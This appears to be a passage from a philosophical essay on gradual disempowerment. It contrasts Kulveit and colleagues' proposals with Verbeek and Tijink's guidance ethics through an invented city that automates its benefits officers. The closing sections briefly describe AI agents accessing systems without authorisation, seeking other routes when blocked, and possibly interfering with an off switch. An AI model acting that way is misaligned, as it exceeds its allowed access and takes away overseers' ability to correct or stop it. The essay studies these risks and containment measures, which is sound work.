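Researchers need a similar measure of how much of an economy's output would stop if people stopped working, which is not the same as how many people have jobs. Suppose a port can run for two days without its dockers, and ten years later it can run for two months. The dockers have lost most of their bargaining power, even if the port still employs all of them at the same wage. Payroll data like Brynjolfsson and colleagues' would not show this loss. Such data could also exaggerate a loss of bargaining power if firms stopped hiring beginners but still could not operate without their senior staff.

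$W$ is hard to measure because nobody can observe a whole country withdrawing its labour. Governments already publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages, which is a starting point. Ordinary strikes offer more direct evidence, because researchers could record how long hospitals, ports and tax offices keep up most of their normal work without their staff, and whether that time is getting longer. They would have to account for how quickly an employer can bring in software once a strike has begun. Even where a strike would work, people may be unable to organise one, so the figure is an upper limit on their influence.

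Measures of money and output leave out people's ability to refuse orders. Researchers could measure this by counting how many officials or soldiers would have to agree before a government could carry out a particular act, such as removing thousands of names from the electoral roll. Influence over culture is harder to measure, because a count of machine-written articles would show that AI had replaced some writers but not whether readers could still change what their culture values.

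Researchers would also need to measure whether institutions respond when people try to correct them. They could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of public opinion with government policy every few years, and record how long an authority takes to withdraw an AI system after the public turns against it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that governments will respond less as citizens have less they can withhold, such as their work. If people's work became much less important in several countries and policy still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would seriously weaken the claim that governments are responsive because citizens are useful to them. If policy stopped following public opinion and voters repeatedly failed to restore the connection, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting loss of public influence than findings that chatbots can persuade people.

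## Whether slow change can be a catastrophe, and what to do about it

Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment an existential catastrophe because they think it would be "global and permanent". How quickly it happened would not affect whether the term applied. If researchers found that several governments had stopped following public opinion, that would be bad news, but not yet an existential catastrophe.

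Slow losses can be very large. In the 1960s, Soviet planners began diverting two rivers to irrigate cotton fields in Central Asia. Over about forty years the Aral Sea, which the rivers fed, lost most of its water, though no single canal emptied it. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that restored part of the northern sea and its fishing, but most of the southern basin is now desert. Someone measuring the water level in the 1990s could have seen how much water the sea had lost, but couldn't have known from that how much people would be able to restore.

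### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Depending on AI or delegating decisions to it for a while isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering. For example, a city that lets software run its traffic lights hasn't permanently lost control of them if it can go back to timers.

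The definition also makes permanence hard to prove. Spaniards lived under Franco's dictatorship from 1939 to 1975 and voted in free elections two years later, so an observer in 1970 who called their loss of influence permanent would have been wrong. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain what would stop people from regaining influence, however long ago they lost it.

Sahoo suggests an explanation, the "reversibility threshold". This is the point after which rebuilding lost human expertise would cost so much, for so long, that no institution could justify the expense when AI already does the work. But that doesn't make rebuilding impossible. Countries have paid ruinous sums for wars, and people who badly wanted their influence back might pay too, provided they could still make their governments spend the money. The explanation therefore works best if people have already lost that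 power over their governments.

A loss is also more likely to be permanent if it is global. Japan's government hired thousands of foreign engineers, teachers and advisers to help modernise the country in the late nineteenth century. A country that had automated away its administrators could hire replacements abroad in the same way, but only while other countries still had some. Nobody knows how close any society is to the point where such a loss would become permanent, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open question.

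### Whether mediation theory can recognise an end

Verbeek and Tijink (2019), in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, a Dutch guide to ethical discussions about technology, compare people and technology to dance partners continually adapting to each other. The guide doesn't describe a point at which the dance ends, so it is unclear whether a mediation theorist could ever say that a slow catastrophe had taken place.

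The best argument that a mediation theorist could call slow change a catastrophe starts from Verbeek's view of ethics. Verbeek says people can't step outside technology, but they can help direct who they become by deliberately shaping their involvement with it. They can do this only if their actions make some difference. If people had permanently lost influence over the systems they live in, they could still interpret those systems, complain about them and adapt to them, but they could no longer shape them. A mediation theorist could object that the relationship between people and technology had become one-sided, without having to say that technology had invaded human territory.

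Verbeek and his co-authors regard taking an active part in how technology shapes us as a moral obligation and a component of freedom, so on their view its loss would matter even if everything else went well. Someone might object that an ethics needn't protect the conditions for its own practice, and that perhaps ethicists should welcome a world that no longer needs their guidance, just as doctors would be delighted if nobody needed a doctor. But medicine is a means to health, whereas Verbeek and his co-authors see taking an active part as more than a means.

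*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals whose outcome isn't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People can be in control in this sense without controlling AI. A combination of people and machines can also set the goals, so the definition doesn't assume human beings untouched by technology. One way to lose control is to become unable to change one's goals, and a mediation theorist could describe the end state as one in which humanity can never again choose a new direction and follow it.

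The best argument against her relies on the same flexibility. If a combination of people and machines can be in control, an economy that AI runs almost entirely might qualify as long as it includes a few people. To say that those people have lost their influence, we have to separate their contribution from the AI's, which seems to restore the boundary Verbeek rejected. He holds that moral intentions always belong to humans and technologies together, so he can't easily say how much of a decision is human.

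Any threshold would also depend on today's idea of agency. A keynote abstract on guidance ethics, published by the International Union of Radio Science (URSI), raises the question of what "agency" means once artificial agents enter society. If the meaning changes along with the technology, people in 2100 may consider a decision their own when we would attribute it to a machine. Our threshold would then reflect today's idea of agency more than any loss they had suffered.

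The difficulty of separating contributions is less serious than it looks, because we don't need to measure each contribution to ask whether the outcome would change if people wanted something else. Similarly, when two people carry a piano downstairs, nobody can say what share of the work each does, but if one lets go and the piano doesn't drop, we know she had stopped carrying it.

It is harder to answer the point about changing ideas of agency. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows why in its measure of how far an AI adviser has disempowered someone by time $t$:

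$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}].$$

$u_0$ stands for the person's original goals and $x_0$ for her starting situation. The first term is how well she could have done by those goals without the adviser. The second is how well she is likely to do by the same goals with the adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violinist could have reached 70 on her own, but after years of advice she is a lawyer, which scores 40 by her original goals. By this measure she has lost 30, even if she now loves the law.

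A mediation theorist would object to treating the violinist's first goals as final. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* also measures, for each set of goals she might have, how far she could still achieve them through her own choices. Under the paper's assumptions, all of these measures fall as the adviser's influence grows. We can therefore recognise this kind of loss without deciding which goals are really hers or assuming that they will stay the same.

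Mediation theorists can therefore recognise an end state if they define it as people's inability to change their relations with technology, whatever they come to want. Verbeek has not proposed this definition, and followers of his who adopted it would have to admit that people and AI systems are distinct enough for us to ask which of them responds to the other.

### Two sets of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They want researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. They want governments to limit AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

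"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. Finally, it calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems serving human values.

*Gradual Disempowerment* expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Limits mean forgoing some of AI's benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the harder firms will try to get around the limits, especially if their foreign competitors face none. Redistribution can backfire by making people dependent on a government that hardly needs them, as happened to households in the invented country.

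AI delegates would increase people's influence through technology, so a mediation theorist would have no reason to object to them in principle. But she would want to know how a delegate changes the person it speaks for. For example, a tenant whose delegate is excellent at negotiating lower rent but poor at getting repairs done may gradually stop asking for repairs.

Verbeek distinguishes governing a technology from steering it. People who try to steer want to control where technology goes and protect humanity from it. People who govern accept that technological developments have dynamics of their own, try to understand how a technology affects them, and design and use it with those effects in mind. Verbeek says this means giving up the idea that we can control technology. Tijink and Verbeek, in *De techniek staat voor iets*, go further and say that pursuing such control is chasing an illusion.

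That is too sweeping. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and production has since almost stopped. Verbeek could call this governing, because the negotiators responded to what the chemicals did. But if governing can include an almost total ban, his distinction rules out much less than it seems to. The distinction is more useful as a warning that one decision is seldom enough. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to negotiate again.

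The practical form of Verbeek's proposal is the guidance ethics approach. He and Daniël Tijink, who leads ethics projects at a Dutch platform for the information society, developed it with a working group that included ministries, the police, care providers, IBM, Facebook and Microsoft. Verbeek and Tijink divide it into three steps:

1. Participants describe one particular technology in the setting where people will use it.
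2. They discuss who is involved, what effects the technology could have, and which values are at stake.
3. They propose actions, which may change the technology's design, its surroundings (including rules and laws) or the way people use it.

Verbeek and Tijink mainly ask "how?" rather than "yes or no?" about a technology, because they think asking for a verdict too early leaves possible improvements undiscussed. Participants can still conclude that nobody should use the technology if it proves incompatible with their values. But Verbeek and Tijink think people can rarely halt development, and they expect improvement to come in small, continuing steps.

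One of their cases is software that UMC Utrecht, a Dutch hospital, tested for its psychiatric department. It reads clinical notes and estimates the chance that a patient will become aggressive, for instance within thirty days. It predicted aggression slightly better than the questionnaires staff were using, and considerably better than their own judgement. To keep psychiatrists from trusting it blindly, the designers could hide its estimate until the psychiatrist has entered her own analysis. The hospital could also provide a "red button" that lets a patient or relative who thinks the software is wrong make staff ignore it and return to the old way of working.

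### A city replaces its benefits officers

Public benefits are a fair test for both approaches. Tijink and Verbeek cite the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as an example of algorithms eroding human responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials' discretion and judgement affect how any law works in practice. The city below is invented, so how each pair of remedies would apply to it is an inference.

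The city has 400 officers, who decide 60,000 claims a year, or 150 each. New software decides a claim in minutes, makes fewer mistakes and would save most of the salaries. The council wants to replace the officers with it.

A guidance session would bring together claimants, officers, developers and councillors. One claimant might say she would rather tell a machine about her debts than a stranger. An officer might describe a man who missed a deadline because his wife was dying, and say that the software would have refused him. They might agree that the software must explain every refusal in plain language, and that any claimant can press a red button to reach a person. They might also agree that this person must record her own decision before seeing the software's. These measures would probably prevent many injustices.

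Kulveit and colleagues could support all of them. They would also ask what the officers do for residents besides deciding claims. The officers, like the clerk with the electoral roll, could refuse an order to remove thousands of households from the list. Kulveit and colleagues would also want to measure how long the city could keep paying benefits without the software, and how that changes over the years.

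Both sides want the red button, but it depends on having enough officers to decide the claims. Suppose 5% of claimants press it. Twenty officers can decide those 3,000 claims, so the city lets the other 380 go. As people get used to the software, the share falls to 1%, and four officers are enough. They can still handle the claims of everyone who presses the button, but they couldn't decide all 60,000 claims if the software turned out to be seriously unfair and the city wanted to withdraw it.

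They would have to train new colleagues. If an experienced officer can train one newcomer every two years, the staff can at most double in that time. Getting from $N$ officers back to 400 then takes at least

$$T = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{400}{N}\right) \text{ years}.$$

| Officers still working | Claims they can decide in a year | Years needed to get back to 400 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60,000 | 0 |
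| 100 | 15,000 | 4 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 600 | 13 |
| None | None | Impossible without outside help |

The city could recruit from its neighbours, unless they had bought the same software and dismissed their officers too.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls what the city needs "governable dependence", which means that people may rely on AI as long as they can observe that reliance, it suits their role, and they keep the abilities they still need. The paper also warns that someone can remain formally "in the loop" while her practical ability to intervene changes. It deliberately leaves open which abilities people should keep, and the two approaches would probably differ on this.

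Someone who accepts Kulveit and colleagues' argument has a reason to set a hard limit. For example, a national law could require every city to keep a quarter of its officers deciding claims, even if the software improves and claimants are happy with it. This city would then have 100 officers and could restore its old system in about four years. Kulveit and colleagues don't propose this law, but it fits their call to limit AI's autonomy in particular domains and subsidise human participation.

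A guidance session could recommend the same law, since Verbeek and Tijink ask participants to consider effects on society and allow for legal measures. But their method doesn't require it. If claimants and officers are content with four officers, the session has met its aim. One city with so few officers poses little danger to the country, so participants in every city could reasonably reach the same conclusion, and the country would end up with hardly any officers.

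Apart from the expense of salaries, the hard limit would give some claimants worse decisions to guard against something that may never happen. Participants in a guidance session would hear from those claimants, whereas the drafters of a national law might not. The city could reduce the harm to claimants by having the 100 officers decide a random sample of claims in parallel with the software and investigating every case where the two disagree. That would keep the officers in practice and catch some of the software's mistakes.

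Sahoo raises a more troubling objection to remedies that rely on listening to people. An institution that offers formal ways to object, and appears to take objections seriously, gains legitimacy that it can use to hand over still more decisions to AI. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering". In this city, the council could cite the session and the rarely used red button as proof that residents had agreed. The objection applies equally to the kind of new democratic procedures that Kulveit and colleagues want. It is a good reason to judge such channels by their results, such as how often a session leads an organisation to drop a technology, though they may still be useful.

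### What agreement about slow loss leaves open

A mediation theorist could accept everything so far, including the law on benefits officers, and still think the idea of an AI takeover is absurd. Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. If so, showing that people could slowly lose their influence doesn't show that an AI system could seize power.

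Verbeek has discussed AI takeover only briefly. Tijink and Verbeek mention warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the historian Yuval Harari that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. They treat these warnings, like the textile workers who smashed looms and the myth of Icarus, as examples of the picture that sets technology against people. In NL AIC's interview *A platform for ethical guidance of AI and digitalisation in society* (2021), Tijink says that people who focus on technological development soon start thinking of doomsday scenarios, partly because of films. These remarks may help explain why the fear is so common, but a fear with a long history can still be justified.

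In 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation, and some AI company leaders called for slower development. Mediation theorists therefore have a practical reason to ask whether they can describe a system that acts against its developers' instructions.

Mediation theorists can easily describe effects that nobody intended. Verbeek and Tijink point out that the printing press contributed to the Reformation, though Gutenberg had no such aim. But an AI agent, unlike a printing press, may respond when someone tries to stop it. If it finds one route to a network closed, it may look for another. To describe this behavior, a mediation theorist has to say that the agent is pursuing something its developers don't want.

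Wellner's claim that AI has a directedness of its own is more helpful here than Ihde's alterity relation, which describes how a device appears to someone, as a chatbot does to its user. The developers may not notice what the agent is doing until it has finished, and an agent can have its own directedness even when nobody is watching.

Chin and colleagues give an ordinary example of the same conflict. When a delivery driver steals his lorry and its cargo, he is in control and the company isn't. The company helped make him the driver he is by giving him his route, lorry and wages, but he could still rob it. People and AI systems can likewise shape each other and still come into conflict. So a mediation theorist can describe a disobedient AI system without abandoning her theory, as long as she gives up the idea that struggle is always the wrong way to think about people and technology.

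She can't use the theory to estimate how likely a takeover is, since that depends on what AI systems can do and how well developers can contain them. Guidance ethics would also be of little use against a system that had begun to resist, because a red button works only if the system doesn't interfere with it. Developers would need to restrict the networks, accounts and tools the system can reach. Verbeek tells ethicists not to act as border guards, but he needn't object to these restrictions, because they are borders between machines and are themselves made of technology. He would also have a reason to favour slower development, because it would allow more time for the discussions he recommends.

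Containing AI systems would not save the benefits officers' jobs, because software that did exactly what the council wanted could replace them all. But without the officers, the city would find it much harder to deal with software that didn't follow instructions. It would want to switch the software off at once, but with only four officers left, it would have to choose between trusting the software and leaving tens of thousands of households without money.
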